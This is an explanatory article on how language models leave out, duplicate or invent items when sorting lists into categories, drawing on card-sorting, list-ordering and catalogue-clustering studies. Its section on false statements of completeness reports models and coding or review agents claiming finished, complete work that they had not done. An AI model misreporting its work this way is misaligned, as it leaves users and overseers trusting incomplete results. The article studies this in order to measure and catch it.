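# Missing items, changing labels and double assignments when large language models sort items into categories

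## What it means to sort a list correctly, and how a model can fail

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sort things into categories. A company might ask a model which of a thousand customer messages concern billing, a political scientist might use one to assign tweets to topics from a list, and a shop might use one to categorize the products in its catalogue. Researchers call this classification, labelling, coding or annotation, depending on the field. Before language models, they did it by hand or trained a separate program on examples that people had labelled. A language model needs only the items and a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language.

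A program built for classification can only return one label for each item it receives. A language model returns text, which may leave an item out, put one item in two mutually exclusive categories, or include an item that wasn't in the input. The text may also differ when someone sends the same prompt again.

### How a model writes a sorted list

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This loop has no built-in checklist of which items have been placed, so if the model ends its answer without assigning item 6 to a category, no error occurs.

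A model can keep track of what it has listed through attention, the mechanism by which each step draws on earlier tokens. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied two small open models as they listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the models raised the scores of all three answers, including those already written. Later layers then attended to the written answers and lowered their scores. The model therefore works out again at each step what it has already listed. Yan and Jia analysed only correct lists, which the models produced from memory, so their result describes how this process works when it succeeds.

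Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, a sentence naming some objects and a second sentence naming all but one of them in shuffled order. The model had to supply the missing object. Parts of the network blocked the copying of objects that had already appeared twice. They distinguished the objects by position, using a separate region of the network's internal space for each. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. Accuracy was only 64% with three objects, but it rose to 86% when the researchers manually set the internal state to the region for the right object. The limit of about ten objects comes from a tiny model and is weak evidence about current ones, but the kind of failure carries over to longer lists and larger models.

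In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) asked seven models to put lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words in order. All of them dropped and added items on long lists. Even when a list was already in order and they only had to copy it, they typically did not do so perfectly every time. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can keep a written tally of the items. Of the models tested, o3-mini was the most faithful to its input overall, but DeepSeek-r1 often copied the list repeatedly in its reasoning and risked losing items each time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are out of date.

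Two runs also differ partly because each token is chosen at random. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T, and the token's probability is then proportional to exp(z/T). A high T makes the probabilities more even; as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Setting T to zero should therefore make labels more repeatable, but several newer models do not allow it. Documentation from LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to many providers, states that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature. Moonshot AI lists the temperature of its kimi-k2.6 as fixed, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that GPT-5-mini accepts no custom value. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning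 models generally do not accept such settings, though GPT-5.2 does when reasoning is switched off. Even at a temperature of zero, runs are not guaranteed to be identical, partly because of how the provider's hardware processes requests together.

### One item per call, or many in one answer

The simplest way around the missing record is to send one item per call. The program that makes the calls then keeps track of the items, storing the answer for item 7 with item 7 before it sends item 8. The model may still return something unusable, but the program's record shows which item has no usable answer. The drawbacks are that every item needs its own call, with the instructions repeated each time, and that the model can't compare the items with each other.

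A multi-item prompt asks for labels for several items at once, so the model's answer has to record which item got which label. The answer can be organized by item ("item 7: billing") or by category ("billing: items 2, 7, 9"), and the choice matters a good deal.

When an answer lists items in numbered order, the numbering helps the model assign each item exactly once. After the line for item 7, the obvious continuation is "item 8", and the model only has to choose a label for it. If the model omits an item, the reader can see the gap in the numbers, such as 5 followed by 7. To assign an item twice, the model has to write two labels on one line or return to an earlier number.

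An answer arranged by category has no such sequence. To write the billing list, the model has to pick out the billing items from the whole input and end the list at the right place, then do the same for every other category. With three categories, there are eight ways in which a given item can appear across the lists. Three put it in exactly one category, one puts it in none, and four put it in two or three. These eight are not equally likely, but the layout permits all of them, and the model has to use the text it has already written to keep to the three valid ones. For example, a message about a double charge for a lost parcel fits both billing and delivery, so the model may put it in the billing list and then repeat it in the delivery list.

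Chen and Fleming (2026) argue in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* that without a skeleton fixed in advance, a model has no criterion for when a list is complete, so it misses some elements and repeats others, even with unlimited length. In their experiment, models listed the control components in technical documents. A single request for the complete list recovered 65.6% of them on average, and the merged answers to four separate requests recovered 92.1%.

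The same layout also makes the error hard to see, because a reader must check every list to find out that item 6 is missing. Models have trouble with this kind of search as well. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. The researchers suspect that models miss gaps because attention needs a token to attend to, and a gap has none. In an answer arranged by item, a line reading "item 6:" with nothing after it would be such a placeholder. Neither paper compares the two layouts on a sorting task, so the case for arranging answers by item is inferred from the mechanism and from results on related tasks.

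### The requirement and the rates

When categories exclude each other, a sort is correct if every input item appears exactly once, with a label from the allowed list, and nothing else appears. *Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) used nearly this definition to accept or reject model output. It required every card to be present, no card to be in two categories and no new cards. The model in this task invents the categories as it groups the cards, so there was no list of allowed labels. The paper instead required at least two categories to contain something, which excludes a sort that puts every card in one pile.

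Four rates measure departures from the requirement and from run to run. Let N be the number of input items.

- Omission rate = input items absent from the output ÷ N
- Double-assignment rate = input items placed in two or more categories ÷ N
- Invented-item rate = output entries that match no input item ÷ N
- Flip rate = items whose label differs between two runs ÷ items compared

An out-of-set label is a category name that was not among the given categories. An item with such a label appears in the output but has no valid label, so it must be counted separately. A schema, a formal description of what an answer may contain, can rule out these labels.

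Herbold's measures of missing and added items also divide by the length of the input, but they count duplicates. An item that appears once in the input and twice in the output therefore raises the figure for added items. For sorting into categories, invented items and double assignments are better counted separately, because they have different causes and need different fixes.

The number of entries in the output equals N, minus the omitted items, plus any extra copies and invented items. A program that only checks that the output has N entries will therefore pass any output with as many omitted items as extra copies and invented items combined.

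### Ten items, ten entries

Suppose a shop has ten customer messages and three categories, and sends the same prompt twice. The model answers by category.

| Category | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| billing | 2, 7, 9 | 2, 7 |
| delivery | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1, 7, 9, 10 |
| returns | 3, 5, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 8 |

Each run has ten entries for ten messages, so counting them reveals no error, but item 6 is in none of the lists and item 7 is in two. In each run the omission and double-assignment rates are both 1/10, or 10%, and the invented-item rate is zero. Herbold's measures would give 10% missing and 10% added. Comparing the two runs would not expose the omission either, since item 6 is missing from both. Comparing identifiers does expose it, as in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), where a program subtracts the labeled sentences from those that should have labels.

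Between the runs, item 4 moved from delivery to returns and item 9 from billing to delivery. The flip rate depends on which items the denominator includes, so a published rate is hard to interpret without that information. Nine items have a label in both runs, which gives a flip rate of 2/9, or 22%. Dividing by all ten items, and treating "no label" as a label that stayed the same, gives 20%. If the second run had put item 6 under returns, the nine-item rate would still be 22%, but the ten-item rate would rise to 30%, because a change from no label to a label would count as a flip. Item 7 has the same two labels in both runs, so it is consistent but wrong. Excluding it from the nine gives 2/8, or 25%.

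Many studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data that score 0.8 or higher and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

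Correcting for chance agreement can sharply lower a reliability score. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, they would often agree by chance. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 44% of items, and they disagreed on 40%, so alpha is only 0.095. In another of his examples, two people agree on nine of twelve items across five categories. Chance agreement is rarer there, and alpha is 0.692.

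For the shop's messages, the two runs take the place of two people. Eight items have a single label in each run, and the runs disagree on two of them, or 25%. Across the sixteen labels, delivery occurs six times, billing three times and returns seven times, so the expected disagreement is 67.5%. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.675, or about 0.63. Item 6 does not affect this result, and would not even if the second run had placed it, because Krippendorff's procedure sets aside an item with only one label, which cannot be paired. Keeping item 7 and treating "billing and delivery" as a fourth label raises alpha to 0.70, because the model made the same mistake in both runs and that counts as agreement. Alpha can therefore be high no matter how many items the model omits, and even when it repeats its errors.

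### Wrong labels and several right ones

Suppose item 8 is "my card was declined" and the model files it under returns in both runs. The label is wrong, but none of the four rates detects the error, because the item is present, has one allowed label, and keeps that label in both runs. To find the error, someone has to read the message or compare the model's label with a reference label.

If every item has exactly one right category, a flipped item must be wrong in at least one of the two runs. The error rate averaged over both runs is therefore at least half the flip rate. For the nine placed items, that minimum is 1/9, or 11%. A flip rate of zero, however, puts no upper limit on the error rate.

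It also fails where several labels are legitimate. The customer who paid twice for a lost parcel has a billing problem and a delivery problem, and a shop that wants both departments to see the message should allow both labels. Item 7 is then correct as it stands, and the double-assignment rate is meaningless for the task. The omission rate is still meaningful, provided the prompt asks the model to write "none" for a message that fits no category; otherwise nobody can tell an item without a label from an item the model left out. Measuring agreement between runs then means comparing sets of labels, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers separate software for this, called mvn-Alpha.

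## Card sorting: models that reported a complete sort when cards were missing

Card sorting is a way to find out how people would organize the contents of a website or app. A researcher labels a card for each piece of content, such as "Track my order" or "Change password", and asks participants to group the cards in a way that makes sense to them. Designers then build menus around the groups that many participants made. Participants create and name their own groups in an open sort, choose from a fixed list of categories in a closed sort, and can do both in a hybrid sort.

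Recruiting participants takes time and money, so designers would like a language model to give them a quick preview of card-sorting results. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2024) describes an encouraging early test in which ChatGPT-4 sorted 40 products from the electronics retailer Best Buy that 200 people had also sorted. The people and the model both produced five categories. In three runs with slightly different prompts, the model's placements overlapped with the human ones by 63% to 77%. Nielsen doesn't say whether the model's output included all 40 products in each run.

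Kuric and colleagues tried the idea on a much larger scale, and they did check for missing cards. The models left out cards and sometimes stated in the same answer that every card was there.

### Twenty-eight card sorts and four prompts

The researchers obtained 28 open card sorts that practitioners had run on UXtweak, a commercial research platform that also funded the study and employs two of the study's three authors. The sorts had 1,399 participants in total. They had between 10 and 87 cards, with a median of 34, and covered subjects from healthcare to network configuration. The researchers excluded sorts with duplicate cards and counted only participants who had placed every card, so the human results could not have missing cards.

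They gave the same cards to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, the latest versions in February 2025, at default settings. They wrote four prompts:

- P1 asks the model to play each participant in turn and write out a separate sort for every one of them.
- P2 asks for a similarity matrix, a grid with all the cards along both edges. Each cell holds the percentage of participants who would put those two cards in the same group.
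- P3 asks for one sort that best represents the participants as a whole, with each card in a single category.
- P4 is P3 without the context, meaning the participants' demographics and the messages they saw before sorting.

The prompts differ greatly in how much the model has to write. For 34 cards and 34 participants, the medians in the dataset, P1 requires 1,156 rows and P2 a grid of 1,156 cells, while P3 and P4 require only 34 rows. In preliminary trials, only GPT-4o produced P1 and P2 outputs worth analysing, so the other models received only P3 and P4. GPT-4o ran each of the four prompts four times on every card sort, producing 448 of the study's 616 outputs. The other three models produced the remaining 168.

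All four prompts tell the model to use every card exactly once and to leave the card names unchanged. Each prompt ends by giving the correct number of cards and telling the model to check that they are all there before displaying the result. The output format does little to help with this check. In P3 and P4, each row starts with a category name, and the example in the prompt lists two animals followed by a plane. Answers in this format are ordered by category, not by input order, so a missing card leaves no visible gap.

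### The errors

Every output had to follow the four rules from the previous section: include all cards, put no card in two categories, add no new cards, and have at least two non-empty categories. A P2 matrix also had to be symmetrical, since card A is as similar to card B as B is to A. The researchers corrected some faults by hand, such as badly formatted files and small changes to card names. They had to generate a new output for 17.14% of the prompts, and one was usually enough.

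This percentage counts rejected outputs, not missing cards, so an output that lost one card counts the same as one that lost ten. If every sort had 34 cards and each rejected output lacked one, about 0.5% of the cards would be missing overall. If each lacked ten, the rate would be about 5%. Some outputs were also rejected for other reasons. Kuric and colleagues don't report how many cards the models lost, so nobody can calculate the omission rate per card from their study. They got the 17.14% after repeatedly revising the prompts to reduce errors such as missing cards.

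They do rank the errors by frequency, without giving counts:

| Frequency rank | Error | Models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cards missing from the output | All four | All |
| 2 | Card names changed, including spaces, punctuation and apostrophes | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Claude | All |
| 3 | Extra blank lines and spaces | Gemini | P3, P4 |
| 4 | Task declared complete, but no result shown | GPT-4o | All |
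| 5 | Matrix not symmetrical | GPT-4o | P2 |
| 6 | Duplicate cards, sometimes in several categories | GPT-4o | P1, P3, P4 |
| 7 | Long or endless recalculation while trying to fix another error | GPT-4o, DeepSeek | All |
| 8 | All cards in one category | DeepSeek | P3, P4 |
| 9 | Almost every card alone in its own category | DeepSeek | P3, P4 |

Omission was the most frequent error and occurred with every model and every prompt. It is less clear how common duplicates were. In their discussion, Kuric and colleagues name omissions and duplicates together as the most prevalent errors, but their ranking places duplicates sixth and lists them only for GPT-4o. The ranking is more specific and so probably more reliable. If it is right, the models left cards out considerably more often than they placed them twice.

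GPT-4o's list of errors is long partly because the study collected 16 outputs from it for every card sort and only two from each of the other models, so a rare error had eight times as many chances to appear. DeepSeek's errors are better evidence of a real difference between models, because it produced as few outputs as Claude and Gemini but made a wider range of errors than either.

Claude sometimes replaced a curly apostrophe in a card name with a straight one. A program that compares names character by character would then report one missing card and one invented card, even though the model had sorted the card properly. Apart from changed names, the researchers found no invented cards. Herbold's finding that models added items to long lists may not conflict with this, because Herbold counted duplicates as additions.

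Errors of all kinds were most common in sorts with many cards. Kuric and colleagues don't break down the errors by number of cards, however, so their study doesn't show whether models can be trusted with sorts below a certain size.

### False statements of completeness

Models often ended an answer with a statement such as "All X cards were included with no duplicates or omissions", where X was the number of cards, and this was sometimes false. Kuric and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern but don't count the cases. Sorts with such a statement may have been complete more often than sorts without one, but a user who relies on it will accept some incomplete sorts.

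One possible reason is that the prompts tell the model to check the cards before it displays the result. None of the four is a reasoning model that could draft the sort first, so at that point there is no written list to check. After writing the list, the model could go back over it, but it could also just end by saying it had checked the cards, since that is a natural way to finish an answer to a prompt that asked for a check. Kuric and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Even going back over the list may not help much, because *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that reviewing models catch wrong additions far more often than omissions.

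The instruction to check had some effect. In some answers the model noticed a wrong count and started again. In one it reported an extra card in a sort of 57, and in another it reported that some of 42 cards were missing. The model sometimes corrected itself up to six times in one answer before reaching a valid sort. At other times, GPT-4o and DeepSeek got stuck recalculating while trying to recover a missing card. No version of the prompts left out the instruction, so it is impossible to say how many omissions it prevented.

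Much newer models still falsely claim to have completed their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The models worked as agents, meaning they could open files and run commands on their own. The tasks included checking a set of mathematical proofs and looking for security problems in a billing service. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once.

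The researchers counted a file as covered if an agent had read even one line that was unique to it. The agents still failed to cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of the incomplete runs, although the prompts included an instruction to report how they had scoped their work.

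The models misled the reader in different ways. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of 100 runs, more often than any other model, but explicitly claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs. In 54 others it did not mention the gap, which is the equivalent of a silent omission in a card sort. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

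Reviewing files is a different task from sorting cards, so these rates don't carry over. An agent can skip a file because opening it takes an extra step, whereas a model sorting cards has all of them in the prompt. But in both tasks, models have reported finishing work that they hadn't finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming. Of the untrue claims it classifies, 235 (69.3%) overstate the agent's success, and the largest group of these, 110 claims, overstates how much of the task the agent finished. In one case, the agent changed a form and the code behind it, and the program built without errors. The agent then reported that all the changes were in place, although part of the task remained undone. The figures cover only untrue claims, so they don't show how often agents make them.

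### Repairing a sort or running it again

Kuric and colleagues first tried to repair faulty sorts by repeatedly prompting the model to fix the problems until its output was acceptable. The repairs caused new problems. For example, the model restored a missing card but put it alone in a new category.

A sort repaired in this way passes all four rules, because the card is present, appears once and isn't invented, and the sort has at least two categories. But the model may have created the category only to hold the card, which is little help to a designer who wants to know what the card belongs with. A rule against single-card categories would also reject some good sorts, since people sometimes leave a card by itself.

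A likely explanation is that the request draws attention to one card when the rest of the sort is already written, and adding a category at the end changes the text least. In a fresh run, the model has no finished sort to preserve and can place the card while it is still forming the groups. The problem should also be smaller in a closed sort, where the list of allowed categories rules out a new one.

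The researchers therefore dropped the dialogue and reran the original prompt until an output passed. They found this more efficient because one new run was usually enough and a dialogue used more computing resources. They give no figures for the dialogue, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Running the prompt again works well at this failure rate. If each run failed independently with a probability of 17.14%, two runs in a row would fail only 2.9% of the time, and a prompt would need about 1.2 runs on average to succeed. Failures were more common in long sorts, though, so those would need more runs. A sort that failed half the time would need two runs on average and would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

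Unlike a successful repair, a fresh run can also move cards that were already in sensible places, so anyone who has reviewed the first sort has to review all of the second.

### Four runs of the same prompt

Kuric and colleagues ran each prompt four times with GPT-4o and compared every result with the human sort. Their main measure was normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how much information one grouping gives about another. NMI does not depend on category names and works even when the two sorts have different numbers of categories.

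The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a sort spreads its cards over its categories. If p is the share of cards in a category, the entropy H of a sort is the sum of −p log p over all its categories. The joint entropy H(A,B) applies the same formula to every combination of a category in sort A with a category in sort B. The mutual information of the two sorts is then

I(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

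and the normalized version, as the software library used in the study calculates it by default, is

NMI = 2 × I(A,B) ÷ (H(A) + H(B))

The result is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 if they have no information in common.

For example, people might sort four cards into fruit (apple and pear) and vegetables (carrot and leek), while a model also groups the fruit but gives carrot and leek a category each. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy of the human sort is 1 and that of the model's sort is 1.5. The joint entropy is also 1.5, so the mutual information is 1. The NMI is twice the mutual information divided by the sum of the two entropies, which is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

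The table below shows GPT-4o's results. The last column gives the standard deviation of the four scores for each card sort, averaged over all 28 sorts.

| Prompt | Mean NMI with the human sort | Mean standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| P1, simulated individuals | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| P2, similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| P3, direct clustering | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| P4, clustering without context | 0.69 | Not reported |

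Simulating individuals, the design closest to a real card sort, did worst. In 5 of the 28 studies, GPT-4o gave every simulated participant exactly the same sort, and in the others the results were mostly noise. P3's sorts matched people's about as well as P2's did, varied less, and required far less text. Some of the variation in P1 and P2 may come from the clustering algorithm that the researchers had to run on those outputs to obtain groups. Leaving out the context made no significant difference.

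Even with P3, about 11 cards on average would have to move to make the model's sort identical to the human one. Scores differed little between models, with means from 0.68 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek to 0.73 for Claude. They differed more by number of cards. Across the four models, the mean NMI for P3 was 0.77 for sorts with up to 26 cards, 0.70 for 27 to 45 cards and 0.65 for longer ones. None of these scores reflects omissions, because the researchers scored only outputs that had passed the rules.

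Kuric and colleagues call the variation between runs negligible, which is fair for their purpose of making sure that chance didn't explain the scores. But the standard deviations measure how much the model's agreement with people varied between runs, and two runs can agree equally well with people while disagreeing with each other. Suppose a second run with the four cards keeps the vegetables together and separates apple from pear. Its NMI with the human sort is again 0.8, so the standard deviation is zero, but the NMI between the two runs is only 0.67.

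In another experiment, MeasuringU, the research firm behind the Best Buy test, ran the same prompt three times to have ChatGPT-4 group about 50 comments on each of three websites. The firm measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. It expected values above 0.9 between the runs but found 0.584 to 0.784. Three human researchers, working separately, agreed with each other at 0.683 to 0.726, so the model was about as consistent with itself as different people were with one another. Averaged over people and model runs, agreement was 0.949 for the theme of comments reporting no problem and 0.631 for the other themes.

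Unlike P3, MeasuringU's prompt let a comment belong to several categories and asked for a separate list of comments that fit none. A double assignment was therefore not an error. If a comment's number was missing from both the categories and the list, the model had left that comment out without saying so. MeasuringU doesn't report checking for such omissions.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the card-sorting experiment on newer models. Adepegba (2026), in *Card Sorting in the Age of AI*, still relies on the ChatGPT-4 test and the study by Kuric and colleagues. The column advises designers to run a prompt three or four times with slight variations before they recruit participants, and to treat cards that move between groups as ambiguous. It does not include a step for checking that the output contains every card.

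*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), a later paper by the card-sorting team, tested how well GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 could predict where people would click first on a screen. GPT-4.1's predictions differed significantly from the behaviour of real participants in 53% of tasks, and neither GPT-5.2's reasoning nor detailed descriptions of the participants made the results meaningfully more human. The newer models are therefore not automatically better stand-ins for people. The experiment provides little evidence about omissions, since a model could ignore most of the clickable areas and still give a valid answer.

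Putting a list in order is closer to card sorting, because every item has to reappear. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put shuffled lists of US presidents and historical events in chronological order. GPT-4.1 never got a list of 20, 50 or 100 events entirely right, but a list failed if any event was misplaced or missing, so this result doesn't give an omission rate. At medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 ordered lists of every length tested without a mistake, so it omitted nothing. The longest list of presidents had 43 names, more than the number of cards in the median card sort. Current reasoning models would therefore probably omit fewer cards than the models of early 2025, although inventing categories is harder than recalling dates. At low or minimal reasoning effort, however, GPT-5 got worse as the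 lists grew, much as the older models did.

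## Grouping a car catalogue and building taxonomies: one prompt for the whole list, or one item at a time

The card-sorting study counted rejected sorts, so it gives no omission rate per card. In a study of car adverts, Gemini models sorted the features in car catalogues into groups and left out 40% of the features on average.

### Sixty missing features in a catalogue of 150

For every car on its site, the marketplace Autotrader UK has a catalogue of that exact version's standard and optional features, with about 150 entries on average. Sellers name the same feature in many ways, so *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) set out to link each phrase in an advert, such as "alloys", to the matching catalogue entries. People did much of the linking, and searching 150 entries for every phrase would have been tedious. The researchers therefore had Gemini models sort each catalogue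 into clusters of related features, which helped them prepare shortlists of about 16 candidates.

The paper appeared in November 2026, but this step used Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, as a backup. Both models are old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

On average, 40% of a catalogue's features were in no cluster and 1% were in more than one. The output also contained entries that matched no feature in the catalogue, equal in number to 7% of the catalogue's features. For a catalogue of 150 features, that means 60 missing features, about ten invented entries, and one or two features in several clusters. The output would have only about 102 entries, so simply counting them would have revealed a problem.

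Some of the invented entries may be real features with altered names, like the cards whose apostrophes Claude changed. But even if all of them were, a third of the features would still be missing.

The purpose of the clusters may partly explain the high rate. The models' main job was to mark the phrases in an advert that mention a feature and to propose matching catalogue entries, and the clusters were partly an intermediate step. Adverts mention only about 8% of the features in their catalogues, so a model could do the main job well without placing the rest in clusters.

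### A different remedy for each failure

The researchers did check the models' answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, wrote the first answer in TOML, a plain-text format for structured data. They preferred it to JSON because it has fewer special characters for a small model to get wrong. A program then validated the answer and, if it failed, passed the task to the stronger model with a prompt that depended on the type of failure:

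| Failure | Next prompt |
|---|---|
| The program can't parse the TOML | The faulty answer, with a request to fix the syntax |
| The marked phrases are in the wrong format | The faulty answer, with a request to fix the format |
| The marked phrases have the wrong content | The faulty answer, with a request to correct the content |
| The answer contains hallucinated material | The original prompt again, without the faulty answer |

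The loop ended when an answer passed or the program reached a maximum number of attempts, in which case it reported a failure.

A file with a missing quotation mark can still contain a good answer, so it makes sense to fix the syntax and keep the rest. Hallucinated material is harder to patch, because a model may build on it if it is left in the prompt. Kuric and colleagues also found that starting again worked better than asking a model to repair a faulty card sort. They reran the same model, while the loop used by Ventirozos and colleagues also switched to a stronger one. Ventirozos and colleagues did not compare their loop with rerunning the prompt, so it is unclear how much the separate remedies for syntax errors and hallucinations help.

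None of the four remedies deals with missing features. In the published pseudocode, the validation function receives the model's answer and the advert but not the catalogue, so it can't check whether the clusters are complete. The researchers also describe checks that removed spurious, duplicated and hallucinated features, but these can't restore missing ones. This is probably why the process didn't catch that the clusters left out 40% of the catalogue.

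### Repairing the clusters

The researchers then completed the clusters with ordinary code. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that features with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The repair had five steps:

1. Attach each missing feature to the cluster that contains its nearest neighbour, meaning the clustered feature with the most similar embedding.
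2. Set the number of clusters, k, to the number of clusters with several members plus one sixth of the number of clusters with only one.
3. Choose k starting points. Each cluster with several members supplies one, the average of its members' embeddings. Randomly chosen single-member clusters supply the rest.
4. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every feature to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its features, and repeats until the groups settle.
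5. Put any features that are still alone into one catch-all cluster.

For example, if a catalogue has 20 clusters with several members and 12 with one, k is 20 + 12/6, or 22. Ten of the single features then have no starting point of their own, and k-means groups them with other features. The researchers wanted fewer clusters because too many would clutter the list that annotators saw.

K-means puts each feature in exactly one cluster, so the repair removes both omissions and double assignments. The catch-all cluster keeps the result complete, but its members may have nothing in common except that they fitted nowhere else.

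To compare clusterings, the researchers used the annotators' choices as evidence of which features belong together. If S is the set of features that an annotator selected for one phrase, then

cohesion = number of features in S ÷ number of clusters that contain them

Suppose an annotator links "parking sensors" to three catalogue entries. Cohesion is 3 if all three entries are in one cluster, 1.5 if they are spread over two, and 1 if each is in a different cluster. A phrase linked to only one entry always scores 1, so its score can't be used to tell good clusters from bad ones.

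| Clusters | Average cohesion | Share of the catalogue in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The models' raw clusters | 1.42 | 60% |
| Repaired clusters | 1.27 | 100% |
| Plain k-means, without the models' clusters | 1.15 | 100% |

The raw clusters scored best even though the researchers counted every selected feature without a cluster as a separate cluster, which lowers the score. A single cluster holding the whole catalogue would get the highest possible cohesion score, but there were at least as many raw clusters as repaired ones, so the raw clusters' lead doesn't come from lumping features into fewer groups. The models seem to have been better than the embeddings at recognizing related features, as long as they placed them.

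The raw clusters were still unusable. Annotators can only select features on the shortlist, and the finished dataset treats any feature that nobody linked as absent from the advert. A model's omission could have become a wrong label in the data, with no record of where it came from.

The repair preserved a little under half of the raw clusters' lead over plain k-means. Some of the loss probably comes from the fourth step, which can move features that the model placed well. Stopping after the first step would have covered the whole catalogue and left the model's groups intact, but the researchers don't report a score for that version.

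### An early comparison: one call or 18,898

Another approach is to prevent omissions by having a program go through the list and give the model one item at a time. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a single prompt for the whole list. The study used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is long obsolete, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest.

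The task was to build a taxonomy, a tree of categories and subcategories, for lists of 67, 80 and 100 nouns. In the one-prompt version, the model received the whole list and wrote the taxonomy in one answer. Some prompts also specified the number of categories, from 2 to 20.

Of the 129 taxonomies made this way, 83.72% lacked at least one item. This is a share of taxonomies, not of items, so it is not directly comparable with the car catalogue figures. With lists averaging about 82 items, an omission rate of 2.2% per item would leave that many taxonomies incomplete if omissions were independent. The taxonomies also contained 51 invented items in total, fewer than one for every two taxonomies.

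The alternative was Cascade-LLM, which the researchers adapted from Cascade, a workflow for crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). It works as follows:

1. The program takes a subset of 32 items and asks the model to suggest categories for each item separately, using several different prompts.
2. The model selects the best suggestions for each item. Code deletes any category name that contains "and", "or", a comma or a slash, because such categories tended to be too broad.
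3. The model judges whether each item fits each of the remaining categories.
4. Code deletes small categories, merges similar ones and arranges the rest in a tree.
5. The program updates the categories for the full list and repeats the process with new subsets until every item has a category.

The original workflow gave crowdworkers eight items at a time. The model tended to categorize several items together, so the researchers gave it one item at a time, which also produced more varied categories.

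Cascade-LLM left out no items and could not add any that weren't in the input. It made an average of 18,898 model calls per taxonomy and took about 44 minutes, compared with one call and 24 seconds for the single prompt.

The calls come to about 230 per item, and most of them compared one item with one category. Covering every item takes far fewer calls if the categories already exist, because a program can send each item once with the whole list of categories. That takes 67 to 100 calls for these lists. The other calls were used to invent the categories, choose among them and test every combination. They produced more detailed taxonomies, with 19 to 24 categories instead of 2 to 8, and let users adjust the number of categories without running the model again.

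Cascade-LLM did not categorize items more accurately than the single prompt. The researchers examined taxonomies from both methods without knowing which method had produced them. Across the three lists, the one-prompt taxonomies had 8 cases of an item missing from a category where it belonged and 3 of an item in a wrong category. Cascade-LLM had 7 and 4. Because it used many more categories, it had more opportunities for error, so its error rate per decision may have been lower, but the numbers are too small to tell.

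### Why a loop guarantees coverage but not correct labels

When a program loops through the items and asks the model to label one at a time, the program keeps the list, so the output has one entry for every input item, whatever the model writes. If the program accepts only a single label from an allowed set, it also rules out double assignments and labels outside the set.

This works even with a very bad model. One that answered "furniture" every time would still produce a complete output without duplicates or invented items. But the guarantee depends on the code. A program that moves on after a failed call without recording the failure can lose an item as silently as a model can.

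If the program asks separately about each category whether an item fits, as Cascade-LLM did, the item can end up in several categories or in none. That is acceptable in a taxonomy where a stuffed animal can be both a toy and an animal. If the categories are mutually exclusive, the program should ask which one fits best.

Later in their project, Ventirozos and colleagues used a loop to link phrases to catalogue features with the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model received one phrase at a time, or several mentions of the same feature, with up to 100 candidate features. The program kept a record for each and deleted any link to a feature that wasn't among the candidates. It found only 3 such links in 10,928 records, whereas entries invented by the older models had made up 7% of a catalogue. The model, the task and the output format had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed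 to the loop.

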